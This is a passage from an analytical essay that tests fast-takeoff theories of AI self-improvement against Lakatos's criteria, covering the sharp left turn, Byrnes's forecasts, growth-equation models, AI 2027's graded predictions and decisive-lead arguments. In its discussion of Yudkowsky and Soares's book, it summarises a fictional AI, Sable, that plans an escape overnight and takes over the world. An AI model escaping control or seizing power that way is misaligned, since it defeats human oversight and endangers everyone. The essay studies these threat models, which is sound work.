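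The usual argument for this, which Pope restates and then disputes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is an analogy with human evolution. Evolution slowly built brains, which then learned and invented far faster than evolution could improve them. Similarly, the slow process that trains a neural network might produce something inside the network that gains abilities much faster than training can add them.

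Genes don't pass on what an animal learns during its life, so human culture opened up a new way to accumulate knowledge. AI training already stores what a network learns, and developers start the next round from there, which weakens the comparison. A second way of accumulating knowledge might still outpace training, but the human case doesn't show that it will.

Later thresholds also changed the role of self-improvement in the theory. Soares wrote in 2022 that self-improvement was still a correct argument for expecting AI to leave people far behind. But he told Christiano that he expected a jump mainly because of whatever threshold humans had crossed and chimpanzees had not, rather than because of self-improvement. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had earlier confused that threshold with the one for self-improvement, and he apologised. He also thought that self-improvement would be harder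 to start in a huge, opaque neural network than in a cleanly designed mind, so it might play no part until after the greatest danger had passed.

This candid admission left the hard core intact but with little to explain. If AI jumps because it crosses some other threshold, the jump will not be evidence that the returns on self-improvement are high.

Christiano asked for predictions covering the next five years. Soares answered that he found it hard to forecast what the field would achieve, and would rather predict how a particular system would do on a particular task. Another participant who shared his view made a more definite prediction. He reasoned that people developed all the modern sciences within a few centuries, without needing separate mental equipment for astrophysics and biochemistry. He would therefore be extremely surprised if researchers found a method for building an AI that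 could do astrophysics as well as people, but the same method did not work for biochemistry. This prediction is testable, but it concerns how broad AI will be, and a gradualist can accept it.

The left turn prediction had no date, so people soon disagreed about whether the absence of a left turn so far was evidence against it. In the comments on *Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review*, an essay from January 2025, one reader was optimistic because abilities had grown fairly smoothly, which let developers learn from each generation of models. The reader conceded that self-improvement without people involved could invalidate this argument. Someone answered, in a reply they themselves called uncharitable, that the absence of a left turn so far did not show that there would never be one. That is correct, but the same reply could be made in any year without a left turn.

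### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built on the principles of the human brain, made a much riskier claim. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models such as those behind ChatGPT will never become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of AI that will, "probably" within 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as one fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. It changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet it produced farming, computers and rockets without being modified for those tasks. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple core of intelligence is still to be found, and that language models compensate for lacking it with enormous amounts of computing power and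 engineering.

He estimates that training an AI of this kind to human level would take about a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this would take around 2 × 10²², which he thinks a single gaming chip could handle. Once the new AI first looks at all relevant to human-level intelligence, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to takeoff, researchers put in millions of person-years over the same stretch.

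In terms of Bostrom's formula, most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think AI will be hard to improve, but the effort going into it will grow even faster. Byrnes thinks the new AI will be easy to improve, so progress will be fast even if the effort stays the same. Self-improvement might then shorten a takeoff that was already short. He thinks Yudkowsky overrated self-improvement, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research has already passed the critical stage.

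Byrnes argues that language models are useful because they learn by imitating human text. Imitation quickly gives them a great deal of human ability, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. In his view, an AI that learned as a brain does would have to start from nothing and would look unimpressive for most of its development. He compares it to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which took hard work to bring to the level of a skilled human but little more to take well past it.

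This brings back nearly all of the 2008 theory, including the small team, the modest hardware, the decisive insight and the lack of economic use beforehand. It treats language models, with their hundreds of millions of users, as earlier developments that do not count against it.

Byrnes doesn't list the observations that would change his mind, but he makes several claims that events could contradict:

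- Language models will never carry out large projects alone. His example is writing a business plan, founding a company and bringing its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help. He expected to learn "quite soon" whether he was right about their limits.
- They will remain research tools, comparable to search engines and programming software, and people will discover the new kind of AI.
- The new kind will be obscure and of no real use in intellectual work until two years or less before superintelligence. Its makers will probably not release it before then.
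- The world economy will show nothing like Christiano's four-year doubling before superintelligence arrives.

The rest of Byrnes's theory depends little on the second claim. He wrote that even if language models discovered the new AI by themselves, he was not sure he would care, because he was concerned with what came afterwards.

The third claim is hard to test in advance. Byrnes expects no sign of the new AI until it arrives, and people who think it will never exist also expect no sign of it.

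Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that a weaker version of the new AI would come first. Developers would run it on the huge clusters they already owned and combine it with language models or have it imitate people too. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also pointed out that language models took many years to develop, even though their core is simple enough to explain in about 30 pages.

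Greenblatt also quantified the comparison with Go. He placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. From AlphaGo Zero's training he estimated a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing power. Going from the skilled player's level to the program's would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which he called very small in some ways but "not that small". For AI in general he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held over the whole range, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

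Byrnes answered that the new AI would start to look impressive only when it was almost finished. He compared language models to the older Go programs, and the new AI to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports the gradualists' view more than Byrnes's. The older programs played quite well, which suggests that language models will do a large share of human work before the new AI arrives. AlphaGo also came from one of the richest companies in the world rather than from a basement.

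Byrnes's theory gives I. J. Good's no support until the new AI appears, and perhaps not even then, because Byrnes's takeoff does not need self-improvement. But Byrnes's revision does what Lakatos asked for, since he predicts something his rivals think very unlikely and gives figures.

### A case for catastrophe without fast takeoff

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue its own goals and kill everyone in the process.

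Collier had expected a defence of fast takeoff but found two sentences about it in the introduction. She called fast takeoff "a key plank" of the case that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made before. She argued that without a radical break between today's AI and superintelligence, people would have more than one chance to learn how to make AI safe. She reports that Yudkowsky, replying to an earlier draft, said he did not believe his arguments depended on fast takeoff.

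Other reviewers found the same premise missing. MacAskill thought sudden leaps now looked unlikely, and contrasted his own estimate of months or years with the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky had considered possible in 2013. He complained that the book goes straight from current models to strong superintelligence, skipping the period in which people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the book, but thought it assumed an AI that "wakes up" too fast for anyone to notice, and said he did not really understand why.

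Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agrees that MIRI had long talked about a rapid intelligence explosion and says that Yudkowsky still thinks one is at least somewhat likely, but he denies that the book's argument depends on one. In the story in the middle of the book, an AI called Sable takes over the world without improving itself much, and the explosion comes only once it is in control. The authors wrote it that way on purpose, and they say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one.

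In the comments, Collier conceded that she had overstated her point by making it about an intelligence explosion, but she still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity". In the book's story, Sable's makers use a new technique to have it think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has a workable plan to escape. Another reader replied that earlier versions of Sable probably had similar thoughts but were too weak to act on them. On this reading, the story's advances are no larger than those between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

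Takeoff theory is about how quickly an AI's abilities grow, while the book's argument is about the first AI that could defeat humanity if it tried. There must be a first such AI even if abilities grow very slowly, and a mistake with that one would be fatal. Harms compares the situation to having one chance to deflect an asteroid, however much people have learned from earlier spacecraft.

The comparison is right about the number of chances but doesn't show how useful the practice will be. MacAskill quotes Christiano, who agrees that people must succeed at the first critical attempt but says they can learn from earlier failures. Harms accepts this but says the authors expect people to learn far too little. The authors may be right, but fast takeoff used to be a reason to expect this, because it left no time to learn. Without fast takeoff, the authors need another reason why years of practice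 on slightly weaker AI would not be enough.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, encountered this when he argued with the book's defenders. In a comment quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he complained that they kept switching between saying that something was true and saying that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. But in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he also calls the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, though they did not persuade him of its thesis.

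Collier's more general charge was that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", since its authors had reached the same conclusion when they expected programmers to write AI by hand. Logically, this is too harsh, because a conclusion can follow from two different sets of facts. Harms says the argument was always that nobody knew how to give an AI the right values, whether it was written by hand or trained as a neural network. But if so, the rise of neural networks can't confirm the argument.

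By Lakatos's standard, the book makes a bolder claim about catastrophe than before, because it predicts that AI will kill everyone at any takeoff speed. If superintelligence arrived slowly and people survived, that would refute the new claim but not the old one, which covered only a fast takeoff. The change brings no progress to the theory of fast takeoff itself, because its best-known defenders have written their main book so that the argument doesn't depend on whether the theory is true.

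The table puts the replies through the five questions as of the end of 2025.

| Question | Takeoff waits for automated AI research | The jump comes later | Catastrophe does not need fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Very wide use of general AI, and no takeoff | The same | AI spent years in the human range |
| Change and date | The trigger dates from 2008, but "nearly all" is stricter than Bostrom's half, and other jobs now come first | The jump no longer depends on self-improvement (Soares, 2022) and needs a new kind of AI (Byrnes, 2025) | Fast takeoff becomes optional (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) |
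| New prediction | Progress speeds up steeply as AI takes over the last research tasks | Soares: nothing dated. Byrnes: from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less, with at most 30 person-years of work | None about takeoff. Safety methods that work on weaker AI will fail on the first AI able to take over |
| Did rivals expect it? | Mostly: Christiano also expected acceleration, but less abrupt | No | No |
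| Observed? | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

### How to divide the blame

None of these replies gives up the claim that self-improvement can sustain acceleration. Lakatos's test covers what a reply adds, but not how much confidence in the core should remain after the anomaly. Anyone prepared to state some probabilities can calculate that with Bayes's rule. They multiply the initial probability of each possibility by how probable the observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

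The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this to Duhem's problem in 1979. His case was a nineteenth-century discrepancy between the Moon's observed motion and the motion astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. The calculation assumed that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory an initial probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6. After the discrepancy, the theory's probability was still almost 0.9, but the assumption's had dropped to about 0.003. Given those figures, the astronomers who blamed the tides were being reasonable. An important reason is that no serious rival to Newton's theory had predicted the discrepancy.

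The same calculation works for takeoff, using invented numbers for illustration. The core, C, has a probability of 0.6. A is the assumption that takeoff, if it comes, comes before wide use of AI. It has a probability of 0.7 and is independent of C. If both are true, the chance of seeing wide use before any takeoff is 0.02. If C is true and A is false, the chance is 0.6. If C is false, there is no takeoff for A to describe, so A makes no difference and the chance is 0.5.

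| Possibility | Initial probability | Chance of wide use first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.0084 |
| C without A | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| Not C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.3164, of which the two rows with C contribute 0.1164. The anomaly therefore lowers the probability of C, the core, from 0.6 to about 0.37. It also lowers the probability of A, the assumption that supporters want to blame, from 0.7 to about 0.47. The core loses a larger share of its probability than A does.

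If people who rejected C had also thought wide use unlikely, the 0.5 would become 0.1. With the other inputs unchanged, C then rises to about 0.74 and A falls to about 0.23. The observation contradicts the theory as stated but makes its core more probable, because the observation was even less likely under the alternatives to the core. With the same other inputs, the core becomes less probable if its opponents gave wide use a chance above about 0.19.

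Michael Strevens proposed a simpler rule in 2001 for cases in which an observation matters only because it shows that C and A are not both true. For independent claims,

new probability of C = P(C) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(C) × P(A)).

With the same starting figures, C falls to 0.31 and A to 0.48. The more firmly one believed A, the more of the blame goes to C. But this rule deliberately leaves out how well each alternative predicted the surprise, which was enough in the example to determine whether confidence in the core rose or fell.

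The combination of C and A, which is close to the theory of 2008, falls from 0.42 to 0.03 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so this result hardly depends on the disputed figure. Any gain for the core, C, appears in the row "C without A". Christiano belongs in that row because he accepted C but expected useful AI first, so his success counts against A but not against C. The opponents who matter for C are those who expect self-improvement to fizzle.

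Anyone who does this calculation with real figures should take the last figure from what those people published before ChatGPT's release, because someone who chooses it later could raise or lower support for the core at will.

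## The theory as equations and dated forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Supporters who said takeoff must wait for automated research still had to say how fast progress would be once AI did the research, and whether it would speed up or slow down. They couldn't work this out from Bostrom's formula, because nobody knew how to measure optimization power or recalcitrance. So researchers turned to a model from growth economics, whose terms they could try to estimate from past data. Some also published dated forecasts, which readers could begin to check within months.

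### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows step by step how it applies to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power yields. Jones's equation for its growth is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

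Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort and the need to coordinate. Because of these, twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, the labour is the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

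d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If *C* stays fixed, this becomes d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *k* is a constant and *r* = 1 + λ − β. This generalizes the equation behind Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison with a bond, but the exponent now depends on λ and β, which people can try to measure in ordinary research.

Progress accelerates if the exponent *r* is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β. Other researchers write the same condition as λ/β > 1, and some of them use *r* for that ratio instead. The exponent and the ratio have the same threshold of 1, but their values usually differ elsewhere. For example, if no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), a ratio of 1.4 corresponds to an exponent of about 1.29.

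Suppose *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months. The percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*r* − 1), so each doubling multiplies it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The next doubling therefore takes 13 percent less time, about 5.2 months, and the one after that takes about 4.5. At this rate, an endless series of doublings would fit within about 46 months. If *r* is 0.8, which counts as a "fizzle", each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and there is no such limit. Efficiency still doubles between five and six times in the first 46 months, which makes the software more than 32 times as efficient.

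### Why the curve cannot go straight up

Modellers usually expect the equation to hold for a while, until it reaches some limit, and none of them seems to expect infinite efficiency. Ord thinks one limit comes earlier than most modellers had assumed.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They find a better method, train a system with it, and use that system to look for the next method. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, however large, so the curve can't reach a vertical asymptote (a date at which it goes to infinity). To reach one, the rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total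 for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, even though they also shrink towards zero.

In the example with *r* = 1.2, the fourteenth doubling would start a little over three years in, when the software was already about 8,000 times as efficient as at the beginning, and would take less than a month. If training and testing a new system takes at least a month, the smooth curve can't be used to predict progress after that point.

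Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI may be able to rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better methods of basic training take months and new chip-making machines take decades. He describes a plausible path on which growth climbs from human speed to a very high machine speed, continues at that steady percentage rate, and then levels off. This would still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

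Ord also warns against reading too much into measurements of *r*. The returns may change further up the curve, so a value above 1 over some stretch doesn't prove that an explosion is under way, and a value below 1 doesn't rule one out. He still counts such measurements as limited evidence. His argument is mathematically correct, but either side could use it as an excuse to dismiss an estimate they don't like.

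The model is also limited because *A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing quantity of AI labour, while Good and Yudkowsky described AI that becomes more intelligent. Ord sees the model as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successor smarter.

### Estimating the returns

The researcher Tom Davidson built a model of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023. The best short account of it is in *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. Davidson first used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do everything people can. He then divided research on software and chips into many tasks, and asked how much more "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) an AI needs to do all of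 them than to do 20 percent. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, which closes the rest of the gap sooner, so there is no single moment when self-improvement starts.

Davidson's model, run with his own settings, predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

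In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth consider what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. In their example, each AI writes one research paper a month. There is one AI at first, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the whole series would be over within 8 months. If the doublings instead take two, six and eighteen papers, they last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls acceleration "foom", an old word of Yudkowsky's that now has a numerical definition,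 and calls slowdown "fizzle".

Before AI does any of the research, one can study this threshold by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the total amount of human research has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated that software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the amount of data that AI needs when it learns by trial and error (1.6) and programs that solve logic puzzles (3.5). A preliminary analysis suggested that the figure for language models was at least as high as that for image recognition.

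They guessed that when AI first does all software research, the time to double efficiency will fall from around six months to one or two. One of their examples starts from that point with a doubling time of one month. With a ratio of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With a ratio of 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but the software still becomes about 30 times as capable within a year.

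Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think these estimates are much less reliable than they look. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they argue that counting the research papers in a field leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a technique used in language models that came largely from work on images. When they use the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their figures imply a ratio of about 0.96 for language models, compared with well above 1 from the count of papers. Allowing for the computing power that experiments need would bring all their estimates below 1. They want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

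The equation therefore turned the dispute over the hard core into a question about the value of a number, which Yudkowsky had called for in 2013. But estimates of that number fall on both sides of 1, so they don't yet support either Yudkowsky or the people who expect a fizzle.

### From a scenario to a model

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By the end of 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.9 times as fast. Early in 2027 AI takes over all of the company's coding, and by the end of that year the company has a superintelligence.

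The story's dates did not quite match what its authors expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but that forecast had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than the best people was 2030, while the forecasting models behind the scenario gave 2027 or 2028.

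In December 2025 the same group published a new model, which covers both the wait for takeoff and the takeoff itself. It has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The December version finds the date by extending a trend in "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete with a given reliability.
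2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The stage ends when its taste matches that of the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, and in others progress fizzles until the company gets more chips.

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from what the group calls a "taste-only singularity", in which an AI with better taste finds improvements that produce an AI with still better taste. The loop accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, a condition much like λ > β.

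The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before it can fully automate that research, and less to new evidence. Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder became mid-2032. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would within three. Two months later, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone was 2029, with a takeoff of about a year.

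The group revised the model again in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The authors prefer uplift and offer a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimated, largely from staff surveys and colleagues' judgement, that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He thought the uplift's excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, which the authors derive from surveys at Anthropic, the date moves to late 2027.

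The update also corrected an omission by adding the time needed to train a new AI. Until then, companies in the model had benefited from a better training method at once. This change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, which fits Ord's argument about generation time.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario with what happened in 2025. It puts the pace of real progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and finds most of the descriptive predictions on track. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The table gives some of the individual results.

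| Forecast in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| Coding AIs begin to work like employees in 2025, while personal assistants struggle to find users | Both broadly correct |
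| OpenBrain leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months in late 2025 | The lead among American companies was 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this |
| By mid-2026 the leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | The authors did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached this level |
| AI becomes much more important to the public | A survey that the authors used showed no progress, their largest error |

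The overall figures depend heavily on how the results are combined. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent in February, or 84 percent using the median. The authors chose the lower figure, from averaging over categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they didn't want those to dominate. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, had been more favourable, putting reality only about a month behind the story at the end of September 2025.

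The improvement between February and August is hard to interpret because the August assessment left out older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. Some of the apparent improvement may come from that omission.

The grade for time horizons has a different problem, because it depends on which baseline is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that led to automated coding in March 2027. But the graph that the authors had shared with readers contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. A test of foresight should use the published graph.

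The forecast that matters most to the theory, the speed-up of AI research, was too high for 2025. The forecasters' estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for its start. In a later exchange with readers, they explained that they had set the starting level too high, before a trial by METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. They therefore thought their grade was "arguably" too harsh. Growth over the year may have been close to what they expected. But in their own models the level of the speed-up drives takeoff, so starting too high was a real error in the part of the forecast closest to the hard core.

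### What the new versions rule out

The 2008 theory had one clear prohibition, which Yudkowsky relaxed in 2021. The equations and forecasts replace it with several others, most of them a matter of probability:

- A software explosion cannot happen on a fixed stock of chips if λ/β stays below 1. Yudkowsky's theory in 2008 contained no quantity that could turn out to have the wrong value.
- The speed-up from AI cannot stay flat while AI gets much better at programming. On Kokotajlo's figures from August 2026, coding uplift should be a little over sixfold by August 2027.
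- An obscure team with few chips should not get to superintelligence first. The models describe leading companies whose earlier AIs already help them substantially. Byrnes expects nearly the opposite, so at least one of the two versions of the theory is wrong.
- A takeoff of hours or days is very unlikely, because AI developers have to train new systems along the way.
- Superintelligence should not remain far off for many years after AI has automated coding. Lifland's figures leave a 40 percent chance that it takes more than three years, so only a much longer delay would count heavily against him.

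By Lakatos's standard, this is theoretical progress. The new versions predict more than the old ones did, and their predictions follow from a description of how AI research works rather than being added separately. The programme also now has a positive heuristic. Davidson's tasks, the separate treatment of research taste and the added training time each replace a simplification that the modellers could see was false. The correction for training time resembles Newton's decision to let the Sun move, since no failed prediction forced either change. The modellers have also listed what to add next, such as the automation of chip design and manufacture.

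The theory has not yet made empirical progress. Its correct forecasts are mostly about revenue and the spread of coding AI, which gradualists also expected. The revenue forecast deserves some credit, because participants in a separate forecasting survey had underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. But it was not derived from self-improvement, and Christiano had argued since 2018 that AI would earn a great deal before takeoff. Nobody has yet observed a software explosion, a takeoff after automated coding, or a clear case of research accelerating the way the models require as AI does a larger share of it.

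Someone who expects a fizzle can use the same equations with a lower *r*. The AI Futures Model gives a distribution of outcomes that already includes fizzles, so a fizzle would not refute it, but would only show that its authors had given too much weight to some of their settings. A fizzle would, however, refute the claim that *r* is above 1, which is the modern form of the fast-takeoff programme's hard core.

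### Can the parameters absorb any result?

Several critics say models like these look more rigorous than they are. After Davidson and Thomas Houlden published the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* in 2025, a reader worried that people would "mistake the formality of the presentation" for evidence about the forecast. The reader did not object to crude estimates as long as the authors stressed how crude they were. The reply was that the tweet introducing the paper had called its answer a best attempt, and that the paper contained at least as much evidence as Yudkowsky's 2013 paper or Bostrom's book. The comparison is fair, but those two works set a low standard for evidence.

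Thomas Kwa made a more specific criticism in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, while his had 8. One of the 33 describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing this assumption could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A model with so many adjustable parameters can fit past data well and still predict badly. In Worrall's terms, data used to set a parameter can't also count as evidence for the model, so the past trends in time horizon, revenue and uplift don't support the AI Futures Model.

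The authors accept much of this. In December 2025 they wrote that only some of the parameters rest on data and the rest are guesses. By August they called the reliance on time horizon a "huge" weakness, which was one reason they added revenue and uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. It would be odd to count this as three separate confirmations, though, because one person had guessed the inputs for all three. The authors also say they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

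The way the authors revise their dates is a separate worry. When an event comes late, they infer a slower pace and shift the rest of the scenario to match. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75 percent coding would be automated in mid-2027. They say that one should also check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely". But they haven't said how slow progress would have to be, or which events would have to go differently, for them to give up the scenario, so almost any delay is compatible with it.

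In their favour, the forecasters keep their old forecasts public, grade them and report the failures. They have also sometimes revised their forecasts against their own inclinations. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noticed that the model gave later dates than his intuition did, and he mostly followed the model. Someone who adjusts parameters only to protect a belief would have changed the model to fit his intuition.

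The change in August that most deserves watching is that the group now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The new condition sensibly separates a question about technology from one about politics, but it also lets supporters blame a missed date on caution or regulation, much as Poincaré's physicist could blame invisible molecules. They can prevent this by saying beforehand what would count as a slowdown. If nobody has held the leading companies back and coding uplift is still close to twofold in August 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast will have failed, whatever parameters he chooses next.

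## Close rivals and the forecast of a decisive lead, 2014 to 2026

Even if self-improvement works as the AI Futures Model describes, several companies could go through takeoff at the same time. The forecast that one project will gain a decisive lead holds only if takeoff is short compared with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, as Bostrom argued in 2014, and if rivals are slow to copy the leader's ideas.

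A small calculation shows why the length of the takeoff matters. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them *g* months behind the other, and capability doubles every *T* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*g*/*T*).

If capability doubles once a year, a follower three months behind the leader is about 16 percent less capable, because the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 2³, and the same three-month delay leaves the follower with only an eighth of the leader's capability. Ord lists this wider capability gap among the dangers of self-improvement because it makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

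An eightfold advantage need not be decisive. If capability means the amount of AI labour that a given stock of chips yields, eight followers, each with as many chips as the leader, could together match it. The advantage is also temporary. The follower catches up three months after growth stops, so the leader has to use its advantage before then.

The calculation assumes slow copying, because it keeps the gap at three months throughout. A follower that copied each advance in about a week would be only 16 percent behind, even with monthly doublings.

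### A decisive lead without a fast takeoff

Christiano had described the future as the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times, with growth spread across many competitors. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this description for the sake of argument but still estimated a chance of 30 percent or more that a single project would become able to take over the world.

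He started from military history. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships appeared. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

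A project can get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret discoveries leads. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its industrial inventions at home, but he thought a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

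Kokotajlo predicted that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition, living on money from investors or governments while they hoarded their discoveries. In his sketch, the leader starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he had assumed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is far short of the 30 years he thought sufficient.

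Within a few months he noticed a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 a year, the leader is a year ahead. If the rival's research becomes ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

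Whether a lead in time survives depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, two projects are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks sharply.

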